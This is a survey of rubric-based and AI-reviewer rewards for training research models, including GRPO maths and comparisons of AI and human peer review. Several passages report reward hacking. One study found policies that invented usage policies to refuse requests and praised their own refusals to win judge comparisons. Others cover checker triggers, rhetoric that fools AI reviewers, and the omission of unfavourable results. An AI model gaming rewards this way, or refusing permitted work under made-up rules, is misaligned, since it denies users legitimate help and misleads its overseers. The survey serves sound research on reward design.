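# Rubrics and AI reviewers as training rewards for research

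## Training rewards for research that has no automatic check

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It writes an output for a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives that output a number, the reward. Training then updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over thousands of rounds, the policy comes to produce whatever earns reward. Nobody has to show it how to solve a problem, but the scoring procedure has to tell good solutions from bad ones.

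In mathematics and programming, a short program can check a model's answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a rule compared that answer with the known one. For a programming problem, a compiler ran the code against prepared tests. The model was rewarded only for correct results and for keeping to the required layout. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

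A task is checkable if a program can mark its result right or wrong. Even on these tasks, the marking is imperfect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. But most of the errors are mundane, such as rejecting "0.5" because the listed answer is "1/2".

Much of research has no automatic check. A program can run an experiment's code and recompute its statistics, but there is no answer key for which questions are worth asking. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that ideation has the weakest check, usually a judgment of whether the idea is new, which poorly predicts whether it will turn out valid. Checks on planning are little better. *Idea2Plan* (2025) defines planning as turning an idea into a concrete, testable plan, and notes that earlier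 work either didn't evaluate plans or looked only at simple traits such as clarity and novelty. Two competent groups may also plan the same study differently, so grading plans against one correct version would fail some good ones.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, warns that language models tend to interpret errors as signals and to be too optimistic about mediocre results. It also distinguishes checking that work is correct from checking that it contributes anything. The same distinction applies to writing up research, where a program can, in principle, check a paper's citations but not whether its argument matters.

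### Three substitutes for a check

When research has no automatic check, the reward usually comes from a second language model, called a judge. Judges for research take three main forms, which overlap.

A rubric is a list of criteria for one task. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement and say the criteria should be explicit, organised, separable from one another and independently verifiable. In the most fine-grained rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no question, so the judge decides whether something is present instead of how good the whole is. By their account, researchers used rubrics mainly to evaluate finished models until about 2023. Rubrics became more common as a training signal after reinforcement learning had worked well on checkable tasks and progress on open-ended tasks had lagged.

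An AI reviewer reads a whole paper and returns a review and a score, as a conference reviewer does. This is appealing because research fields already use reviews to sort papers, so researchers can compare the AI's output with past reviews and decisions.

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives the score or verdict that serves as the reward. Older judges were scalar, giving a number with no explanation. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative judge that compares two answers. For a conversational question, the judge writes its own rubric, with weights and a justification, and then assesses both answers against it. For a mathematics or coding question, it solves the problem itself before choosing. It was trained first to imitate reasoning written by stronger models and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when its verdict matched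 the recorded preference and −1 when it did not. The judge's verdicts can therefore be checked during training as long as someone has recorded which answer is better. For research ideas, those records are scarce, and experts often disagree about them.

### Scoring with a weighted rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave the rubric reward its standard form. A task has k criteria. Criterion j has a weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The reward is the weight earned divided by the weight available:

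r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total keeps rewards between 0 and 1, so tasks with long and short rubrics are comparable. If k = 1, w₁ = 1 and c₁ is "the answer matches the key", the formula returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A checkable task is therefore one whose rubric has a single criterion that can be marked without a language model.

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively, so that avoiding the mistake earns the weight. The invented rubric below applies those weights to a plan for studying whether evening screen use shortens teenagers' sleep.

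| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a comparison group without evening screens | 1.0 | yes | 1.0 |
| Measures sleep with a device, not a questionnaire | 1.0 | no | 0 |
| Justifies the number of participants | 0.7 | yes | 0.7 |
| Gives a timetable | 0.3 | no | 0 |
| Avoids treating a correlation as proof of cause | 0.9 | yes | 0.9 |
| Total | 3.9 | | 2.6 |

The reward is 2.6 / 3.9, or 0.67. Adding a timetable would raise it to 0.74, and measuring sleep properly would raise it to 0.92. But the timetable is far easier to add, and a policy under training will learn to earn easy marks as well as hard ones. None of the five criteria in the table covers whether the study is worth doing. A better judge would mark these criteria more accurately but still not assess the study's worth, which is why Gupta and Joshi distinguish the judge's errors from the rubric's.

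A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. On a held-out part of HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, a policy trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 marks scored 23.9%. Training with rubrics raised this to 35.9%, but only to 32.0% when the model that wrote them had no reference answer. In these runs, the judge used the whole rubric to give one overall mark; adding up marks for each criterion did somewhat worse. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied both the training rewards and the test marks, so some of the gain could come from a better fit to how that model marks answers. The relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, was smaller, at up to 7%, but is easier to trust. A later experiment applied the method to research plans,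 with rubrics taken from published papers.

### Why only differences within a group matter

Most of the training runs in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a cheaper alternative to methods that train an extra model to predict the expected reward. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average as the yardstick. Each output gets an advantage:

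advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy writes four research plans, A to D, and a fair judge gives them 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so plan A's advantage is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.224, or +1.34.

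| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair judge | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Harsh judge, halves every mark | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Lenient judge, adds 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Advantage under all three | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Judge that confuses A and D | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Advantage under that judge | −1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | +1.34 |

The harsh and lenient judges train the policy exactly as the fair one does. The judge in the last rows gives the same average score as the fair judge, but it trains the policy to write more plans like D. A judge's overall generosity cancels out, so a judge of research needs to rank attempts at the same task correctly.

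If a judge is so lenient or so harsh that every plan in the group gets the same mark, all advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. The leniency also has to be uniform, because a judge that is generous only to confident prose changes the order of the plans. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small gaps. Marks of 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47 give the same four advantages as the fair judge's marks above, so if those gaps of 0.02 are only noise in the judge, the noise affects training as much as real differences in quality would.

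The judge's ranking also doesn't have to be right every time. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analysed GRPO with a judge that only accepts or rejects and makes random errors. The direction of learning depends on J, the share of good outputs the judge accepts minus the share of bad outputs it accepts (its false-positive rate). The policy improves when J is above zero, though more slowly as J shrinks. It drifts when J is zero and gets worse when J is below zero. A lenient judge that accepts 90% of good outputs and 60% of bad ones has a J of 0.3, as does a severe judge that accepts 40% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. In practice, the two are not quite equal. Gupta and Joshi report that in the group's coding experiments at that J, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

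### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

All of that assumes the policy cannot influence the errors. But training favours whatever earns high reward, so if some kind of bad output reliably scores well, the policy tends to learn to produce it. Reward hacking is raising the reward without doing the task better. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher reward still means better work. Both are cases of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

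Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large "gold" judge played the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller judges learned from the labels, and the policy then optimised against a small judge. As optimisation went on, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, even as the small judge's score went on climbing. For the simplest method, which samples n answers and keeps the one the judge likes best, the gold score followed

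R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original policy's (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between distributions), and α and β depend on the judge. The peak lies at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

The true score falls only if the judge has some fault other than plain noise. Gao and colleagues showed that if the judge's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, hard optimisation would leave the true score below the judge's score, but the true score would keep rising. Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately introduced such faults. When a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted outputs containing the trigger "python", accuracy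 ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the fault occurred only half the time, the policy did not exploit it and training ran almost normally.

Training the judge on more data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons the judge learned from. If that relationship holds, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. Expert comparisons of research proposals come in hundreds or thousands, so this law leaves little room for long training against a judge that learned only from them.

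*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-judge design with current language models. When the training judges gave a score straight away, the policies' scores from the gold judge rose and then fell, as in earlier work. Policies trained on judges that reasoned first kept scoring well with the gold judge, but their outputs showed that they had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note assessing the refusal as appropriate. One small model used this strategy to win about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark, where a different model, GPT-4.1, was the judge.

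### Four questions for every case

These results suggest four things to ask wherever a judge's score serves as a reward for research.

1. Does the judge agree with experts? This is the cheapest thing to measure, usually on a fixed set of papers or proposals. Under GRPO the relevant comparison is between several attempts by one policy at one task, and telling those apart is probably harder than telling a strong paper from a weak one.

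2. Does training on the judge improve the work? Agreement does not settle it. After fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues' two kinds of judge came close to each other in agreement with the gold judge, and then trained very different policies. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics checker that was far more accurate than the rule it replaced and added only 0.8 points when it served as the reward.

3. Does the judge hold up when the policy optimises against it? A false-positive rate from before training describes outputs that nobody had tuned to please the judge. Experiments with rubric judges have since measured how that rate moves during training.

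4. Did something other than a similar judge confirm the gain? Many studies use a held-out judge, usually a stronger model that never supplies the reward. That catches tricks peculiar to the training judge, but language models share blind spots: in one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. Blinded human experts, an answer key or the result of an actual experiment would be better evidence, and all of them cost more or exist for fewer tasks.

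## AI reviewers compared with human reviewers

Paper review is the easiest place to measure whether an AI judge agrees with experts, because thousands of past reviews and decisions are on record. But experts disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them.

### How far human reviewers agree

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice sent part of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that in 2021, when this was done with 10% of submissions, the committees made different accept-or-reject decisions on 23% of those papers. It also reports that about half of the accepted list would change if the conference ran its review again. The smaller 2014 experiment, which covered 166 papers, gave much the same result. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*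 (2024) lists the counts.

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. In its account of the experiments, NeurIPS (2021) compares this with the 37.5% expected if each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Expert review therefore produced only about a third less disagreement than random selection would have.

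Raw agreement is a poor way to score a judge here, because a judge that rejected all 166 papers would have agreed with either committee about 74% of the time, as often as the committees agreed with each other. Correlation is a fairer measure. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two sets of marks are unrelated. If an acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the two committees' decisions correlate at 0.33.

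The correlation of 0.33 between the committees' decisions limits how well any judge can predict them. Suppose each paper has a fixed chance of acceptance and the committees decide independently. A judge that knew every paper's chance exactly would have a correlation of √0.33, or about 0.57, with one committee's decisions. No judge working from the paper alone could do better, because the rest depends on which reviewers the paper got. A judge with better taste than the reviewers would face the same limit and might well score lower.

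### Agreement on scores

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and human reviews at ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference. It covers all 75,800 reviews of the conference's 19,490 papers. A detector classed 21% of those reviews as fully AI-generated. In a simulation, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reviewed 60 of the papers, chosen at random. The correlations below are between pairs of individual scores for the same paper.

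| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two human reviewers, all ICLR papers | 0.18 |
| Two human reviewers, the 60 papers | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.1 and a human reviewer | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a human reviewer | 0.12 |
| Either model and a human reviewer, pooled | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 |

Baumann and colleagues rightly call the 0.15 correlation weak, but two human reviewers of the same papers agreed no better. An AI reviewer predicted a human reviewer's opinion about as well as another human reviewer did. The pooled figure also understates GPT-5.1's agreement with human reviewers, partly because the two models use different parts of the scale, which lowers the correlation when their scores are combined.

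Other studies often report higher correlations, partly because many compare the AI's score with the average of a paper's reviewer scores, which is less noisy than a single score. Given how much the human reviewers of the 60 papers agreed, a correlation of 0.26 with one reviewer implies about 0.44 with the average of four. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports 0.33 to 0.54 for one AI reviewer, depending on the conference.

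How closely AI scores match human scores depends heavily on the model. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), which used 50 ICLR papers, one model's scores correlated at 0.62 with the average human score and another's at −0.01. If the reviewers of those papers agreed with each other about as much as reviewers did at ICLR 2026, the highest correlation to expect with the average of four human scores is between 0.62 and 0.68, so the better model was close to the limit. But with only 50 papers, its true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.77.

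AI reviewers also give higher scores than human reviewers. In the ICLR simulation, GPT-5.1 gave an average of 7.3 out of 10 and Claude 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. This is the least worrying difference for training, because a uniform bonus cancels out under GRPO, and it is easy to change with a different prompt. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) tested five AI reviewers on 120 ICLR papers. With a standard prompt, all five scored above the human average, by 0.4 to 2.9 points, but with a strict prompt, three scored below it. The strict prompt lowered the average score from the most generous reviewer, Gemini 3.5 FL, by 1.3 points, but barely improved how it ranked the papers. Its rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.45 to 0.46.

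### Predicting acceptance

Baumann and colleagues also tested how well scores predict which papers the conference accepted, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. For example, if two accepted papers have scores of 7 and 5, and three rejected papers have 6, 4 and 3, the accepted paper has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, so generosity has no effect here either.

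On the 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review, average human scores predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822, and average AI scores with an AUC of 0.710. This gap is a poor measure of who judges better. The people who decide on acceptance read the reviews first, so a high human score partly causes the acceptance that it seems to predict. They read the AI-generated reviews too, but papers had about four reviews each and roughly one review in five was AI-generated, so the human average was usually based on more reviews.

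A stricter comparison, limited to the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, supports this. The human AUC was 0.798 and the AI AUC was 0.751, a gap less than half the size of the original. The average of all human and AI reviews predicted decisions best, with an AUC of 0.884 on the 8,015 papers. Either the AI reviews contained information that the human reviews lacked, or the decision-makers took the AI reviews into account.

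Another problem with the AI scores is that a person submitted each of those reviews and may have chosen the number even if a model wrote the text. A cleaner test would use AI reviewers whose output the committee never sees, and compare both their scores and one committee's scores with the decisions of a second, independent committee.

### Why averaging AI judges removes less error

Human reviewers are noisy, so conferences assign several to each paper, and their errors partly cancel. Using several AI reviewers helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and there are signs that they often make the same ones.

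Baumann and colleagues measured how alike reviews are by turning each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content and wording. They then computed the cosine similarity of pairs, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. In the simulation, two human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811, compared with 0.882 for two AI reviews. In the sections on weaknesses and questions alone, the average was 0.658 for human reviews and 0.835 for AI reviews. AI reviews of different papers were also more alike than human ones, with a similarity of 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for Claude, compared with 0.470 for human reviews. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in 21.7% of Claude's reviews, while the most common phrases in the real ICLR reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

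Some of this comes from giving both models one fixed prompt. Among reviews that people submitted to ICLR, the gap across papers was much smaller (0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews versus 0.467 for the rest). Reviews can also have similar wording without containing similar errors.

GPT-5.1's scores correlate with Claude's at 0.49, though both models' scores correlate only weakly with those of human reviewers. If the models agreed only because both recognise the qualities that human reviewers recognise, the figures in the table imply that their scores would correlate at about 0.2 (0.26 × 0.12 / 0.14). The models therefore seem to share some preferences that human reviewers lack, although 60 papers are too few to say how large the effect is. These preferences could be shared errors. They might instead track real quality that people miss, but nothing in the data shows that they do.

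The cost of shared errors is easy to work out. Let each judge's error have a variance of 1, and let the errors of any two judges correlate at ρ. The average of n judges then has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

The table compares independent judges with judges whose errors correlate at 0.5, a value chosen for illustration.

| Judges averaged | Error variance, independent errors | Error variance, errors correlated at 0.5 |
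|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Ten correlated judges do worse than two independent ones, and adding more judges never brings the variance below 0.5. The remaining variance is the dangerous part for a training reward, because a policy can learn to exploit a preference the whole panel shares.

### The quality of the criticisms

AI reviewers do better at criticising papers than at scoring them. The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 meeting of a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in stages. It could run Python code and search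 the web, and it criticised and revised its own draft. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The system gave no scores or recommendations, so the trial did not test how well it could rank papers.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, rating reviews on scales from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). On the other three, respondents found AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions. Respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews were AI-generated. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members, possibly because an AI review with no score seemed less of a threat to their paper.

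Committee members were more guarded. Almost half (49.4%) agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

A test with planted errors found the same weakness. Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert 783 flaws into published papers, one per copy. The full system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It caught 76% of the flaws in correctness and 75% in evaluation, but only 45% in significance. The test counts only the planted flaws caught, so false alarms don't lower the score.

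Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had experts check for false alarms too. They took 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences from Nature and its sister journals, along with the published human reviews. Agents built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to supplementary files and code. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms. They marked whether each criticism was correct, if so whether it mattered, and if it mattered, whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

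GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a composite of the three ratings, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models' scores were not significantly different from the best human reviewer's, and all three models scored higher than the lowest-rated human reviewer on every rating. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported by evidence. Of the issues the AI reviewers raised, 26% were not mentioned by any human reviewer.

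Most of the incorrect criticisms came from misunderstanding a subfield's conventions, losing track of material across long papers and supplements, or inflating minor issues. The AI reviewers' criticisms also overlapped with each other more than human reviewers' did, at 21% against 3%. This overlap in substance is better evidence of shared thinking than the similarity of wording at ICLR.

The comparison favoured the AI reviewers in one respect. Kim and colleagues told them to make at most five criticisms, and each came with quotations as evidence. The human reviewers had written for an editor with no such limit, and averaged 8.8 criticisms. A short list of well-documented points tends to score higher on these ratings than a long list that includes small corrections. All 82 papers had been good enough for publication, so the study could not test whether an AI reviewer can tell a strong paper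 from a weak one.

### Reviewers trained for the job

In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (4 billion parameters) to find flaws in a paper's argument. They collected 23,215 criticisms of 989 ICLR submissions, about 62% of them from human reviews and the rest from a language model. GPT-5.4 then labelled each criticism as sound if its premises were right, and as substantive if it cast real doubt on a main claim or the central evidence for it. Only 27% were both. On a sample of 226 criticisms, GPT-5.4's labels correlated with those of three human experts at 0.62, about as well as the experts' labels correlated with each other (0.60).

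The reward combines two quantities. Precision (P) is the share of the model's criticisms that are sound and substantive, and recall (R) is the share of the known good criticisms that the model found. The reward is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.2 has an F1 score of 0.32, well below the plain average of 0.5, so it can't make up for missing most flaws by being careful about the few it reports. After imitation training and then GRPO, PaperCritic averaged an F1 of 45.1% on held-out papers, compared with 11.2% for its base model. The best frontier model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 39.3%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 39.1%. Claude Opus 5 found more of the known flaws than PaperCritic (74% against 51%), but a smaller share of its criticisms held up (29% against 47%).

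GPT-5.4 supplied the labels, taught the soundness judge used in training, and graded the results, so PaperCritic may partly have learned GPT-5.4's preferences. Ryu and colleagues therefore repeated the grading with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and PaperCritic still led, 44.4% to 33.3%. They also asked seven experts to compare PaperCritic with DeepSeek's model on one paper each. Five preferred PaperCritic, which is consistent with the model grading, but the sample is too small to settle much.

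Removing the judge of soundness from the reward cut precision from 47% to 13%. Removing the reward for recall raised precision to 65%, but the model found only 10% of the known flaws. In both cases, the policy learned to maximize the remaining reward and did worse on what the removed part had rewarded.

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, instead rewarded a model for writing reviews that resembled human ones. A scoring model compared each generated review with a real one. The reward also covered format, citations and the number of literature searches, and it penalized any reference the model had not found through its search tool.

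Annotators preferred InternReviewer's reviews to human-written ones in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred its untrained base model's reviews in 80%, and those of GPT-5.2, which had no special training, in 90%. All the reported rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 comparisons per system. If so, the gain from training amounts to a single comparison. The clearest improvement was in citations, which a program could check. Their average score rose from −0.82 to +0.86, on a scale where −1 is the penalty for an invented reference.

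### Finding errors and ranking papers

These results support using AI reviewers to find errors, but a training reward needs to rank several pieces of work correctly. PaperCritic's training leaves out novelty, interest and the decision to accept. Su and colleagues removed reviewers' ratings from their data because the available ratings had often changed after discussion with the authors and no longer matched the first review.

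An AI reviewer can score papers much as human reviewers do and still miss most of the logical errors in them. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, tested AI reviewers on 115 papers that each contained one planted logical error, and also measured how close their scores came to the average human score. CycleReviewer and DeepReview, two systems trained to imitate human reviews, missed the human score by only about 1.4 points on a 10-point scale, but they reported 2% and 5% of the planted errors. The ProReviewer system, trained on the same papers with rewards for both score matching and the quality of its critique, missed the score by about 1.1 points and reported 27% of the errors.

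How closely an AI reviewer's scores match human scores is a weak test of how well it ranks papers. A reviewer that gave every paper the conference's average score would often be close to the human score, but its scores couldn't be used to tell better papers from worse ones.

Counting errors would not produce a good ranking either. A policy rewarded for work with few flaws could learn to make small, safe claims, because these give a reviewer little to criticize. An error-finder would be more useful as one part of a reward, for example to mark down plans with a serious flaw, while another judge assesses whether the work is worth doing, which is where the AAAI-26 reviews were weakest.

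There is only modest direct evidence that AI reviewers rank papers as human reviewers do. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.44 with the average human score means that an AI reviewer puts two randomly chosen papers in the same order as the human average about 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.62, it does so about 71% of the time. Rad and colleagues showed that a judge only somewhat better than chance can still train a policy if its errors are random, but the agreement between GPT-5.1 and Claude suggests that some of the AI reviewers' errors are systematic.

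Those percentages also come from papers by different authors on different subjects. One policy's attempts at the same task are probably harder to tell apart, so differences in style could affect reviewers' judgments more. The closest test here is Baumann and colleagues' rewriting experiment, in which AI reviewers on average scored reworded papers above the originals, even though the rewriting involved no new experiments.

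## AI-written papers judged by AI reviewers: Agents4Science and The AI Scientist

People wrote almost all the papers in the comparisons so far. A policy that is learning to do research would give its judge AI-written papers, which can read well but contain invented results or references. Agents4Science, a conference for AI-written papers, and The AI Scientist, an automated research system, both had AI reviewers evaluate such papers and then asked human experts for their opinion. Several groups did the same in 2026.

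### The Agents4Science conference

Agents4Science, held online on 22 October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. The organisers describe the conference in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025). It received 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each reviewed the remaining 253, following the NeurIPS guidelines and scoring from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4.0 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

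Before the conference, the organisers calibrated the AI reviewers on anonymised papers from ICLR 2022 and ICLR 2025. They kept revising the instructions to raise the correlation between the AI scores and the average human score. All three models got the same prompt, but their scores differed widely.

| AI reviewer | Average score | Average distance from the human score (79 papers) |
|---|---|---|
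| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini's distance of 2.73 is more than half the width of the scale. If Gemini's score was nearly always the higher one, the human experts' scores averaged at most about 3.3 (6 − 2.73), well below the 4.0 that the AI panel had required. Some of that gap arises because the papers were chosen for their high AI scores, which favours papers that the AI reviewers overrated.

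The three models' scores had an average correlation of 0.48, so their rankings of the papers partly matched. But a reviewer's tendency to give high scores matters more with a fixed cut-off than under GRPO. A paper needed a total of at least 12 from the three reviewers to pass, so a 6 from Gemini was enough even if the other two each gave it a 3. Anand's informal analysis of the public reviews, *can ai replace human paper reviewers*, found that all 751 AI reviews gave their confidence as 5 out of 5, so stated confidence couldn't help in deciding which reviewer to trust.

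Human experts scored only the 79 papers that the AI reviewers had passed, and the organisers then turned down 31 of them (39%). Nobody measured how many of the 174 papers that the AI reviewers rejected were good, so Rad and colleagues' J, the gap between the shares of good and bad outputs that a judge accepts, is unknown for these reviewers. Also sending the experts a few dozen of the 174, chosen at random, would have given a first estimate of both.

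### Reviews, references and human help

Some of the AI reviews were useful. Reviews from all three models pointed out that one paper's abstract contradicted its results, and one review caught a statistic given as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that tries to improve on an existing paper, and its developers submitted three of the system's papers to the conference. The AI reviewers found them technically sound and clear, but criticised their small gains, modest novelty and lack of comparisons with other methods. The developers agreed with these criticisms, and the conference rejected the papers.

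Other reviews were far too positive. Gemini's review of one paper called it groundbreaking and "technically flawless", but the human expert suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the authors had shown only the favourable results. This kind of error is a serious problem in a training reward, because a policy can easily learn to leave out unfavourable results.

The organisers also ran an automated web search for every reference. About 44% of the submissions (111 papers) had no references that looked invented, while the other 142 had at least one that the search could not match. Some of the unmatched references may be real but hard to find. A program can run this check on every output during training without relying on a judge's opinion.

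Authors reported how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages, from hypothesis to writing. Papers with at least 95% AI work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers, which implies an acceptance rate of about 12% for these papers and 21% for the rest. This is weak evidence that human involvement helped, because only about seven of these papers were accepted. Papers in which AI did at least half the work at every stage made up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers, so the difference almost disappears under this looser definition.

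### The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer

The AI Scientist, developed by the company Sakana AI with university researchers, proposes ideas, searches the literature, writes and runs code, and writes a paper on the results. Its developers also built an AI reviewer to compare versions of the system inexpensively. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that the first one, based on GPT-4o, correlated at 0.18 with the average human score on 500 ICLR papers, while two human reviewers correlated at 0.14 with each other. These figures don't show that the AI reviewer is better than a person, because a human reviewer who correlated at 0.14 with individual colleagues would correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three of them.

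*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes its replacement, the Automated Reviewer. OpenAI's o4-mini reads the text of a paper and writes five separate reviews. The same model then takes the role of area chair, the person who recommends a decision at a conference, and combines the five into one review with a verdict. All five reviews come from the same model and prompt, so they share the same biases.

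Yamada and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024. For comparison with human reviewers, they measured how well one committee's decisions predicted the other's in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

| Measure | Automated Reviewer (ICLR) | Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 66% |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Plain accuracy | 65% | 73% |
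| Rejected papers it accepted | 45% | 17% |
| Accepted papers it rejected | 17% | 52% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. For the Automated Reviewer, this is (83% + 55%) / 2, or 69%. Its plain accuracy is 65%, which is no higher than it would get by rejecting every paper.

The human and AI figures come from different papers at different conferences. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that no better comparison was available. The difference matters most for F1, which tends to be higher when a conference accepts more papers. ICLR accepted about 35% of the papers in the test, while NeurIPS accepted about 27%. If the Automated Reviewer had the same error rates at NeurIPS's acceptance rate, its F1 would be about 0.54, and its lead over the human committee would shrink by more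 than half. F1 also favours generous reviewers. A program that accepted every ICLR paper in the test would score 0.52, above the human committee's 0.49.

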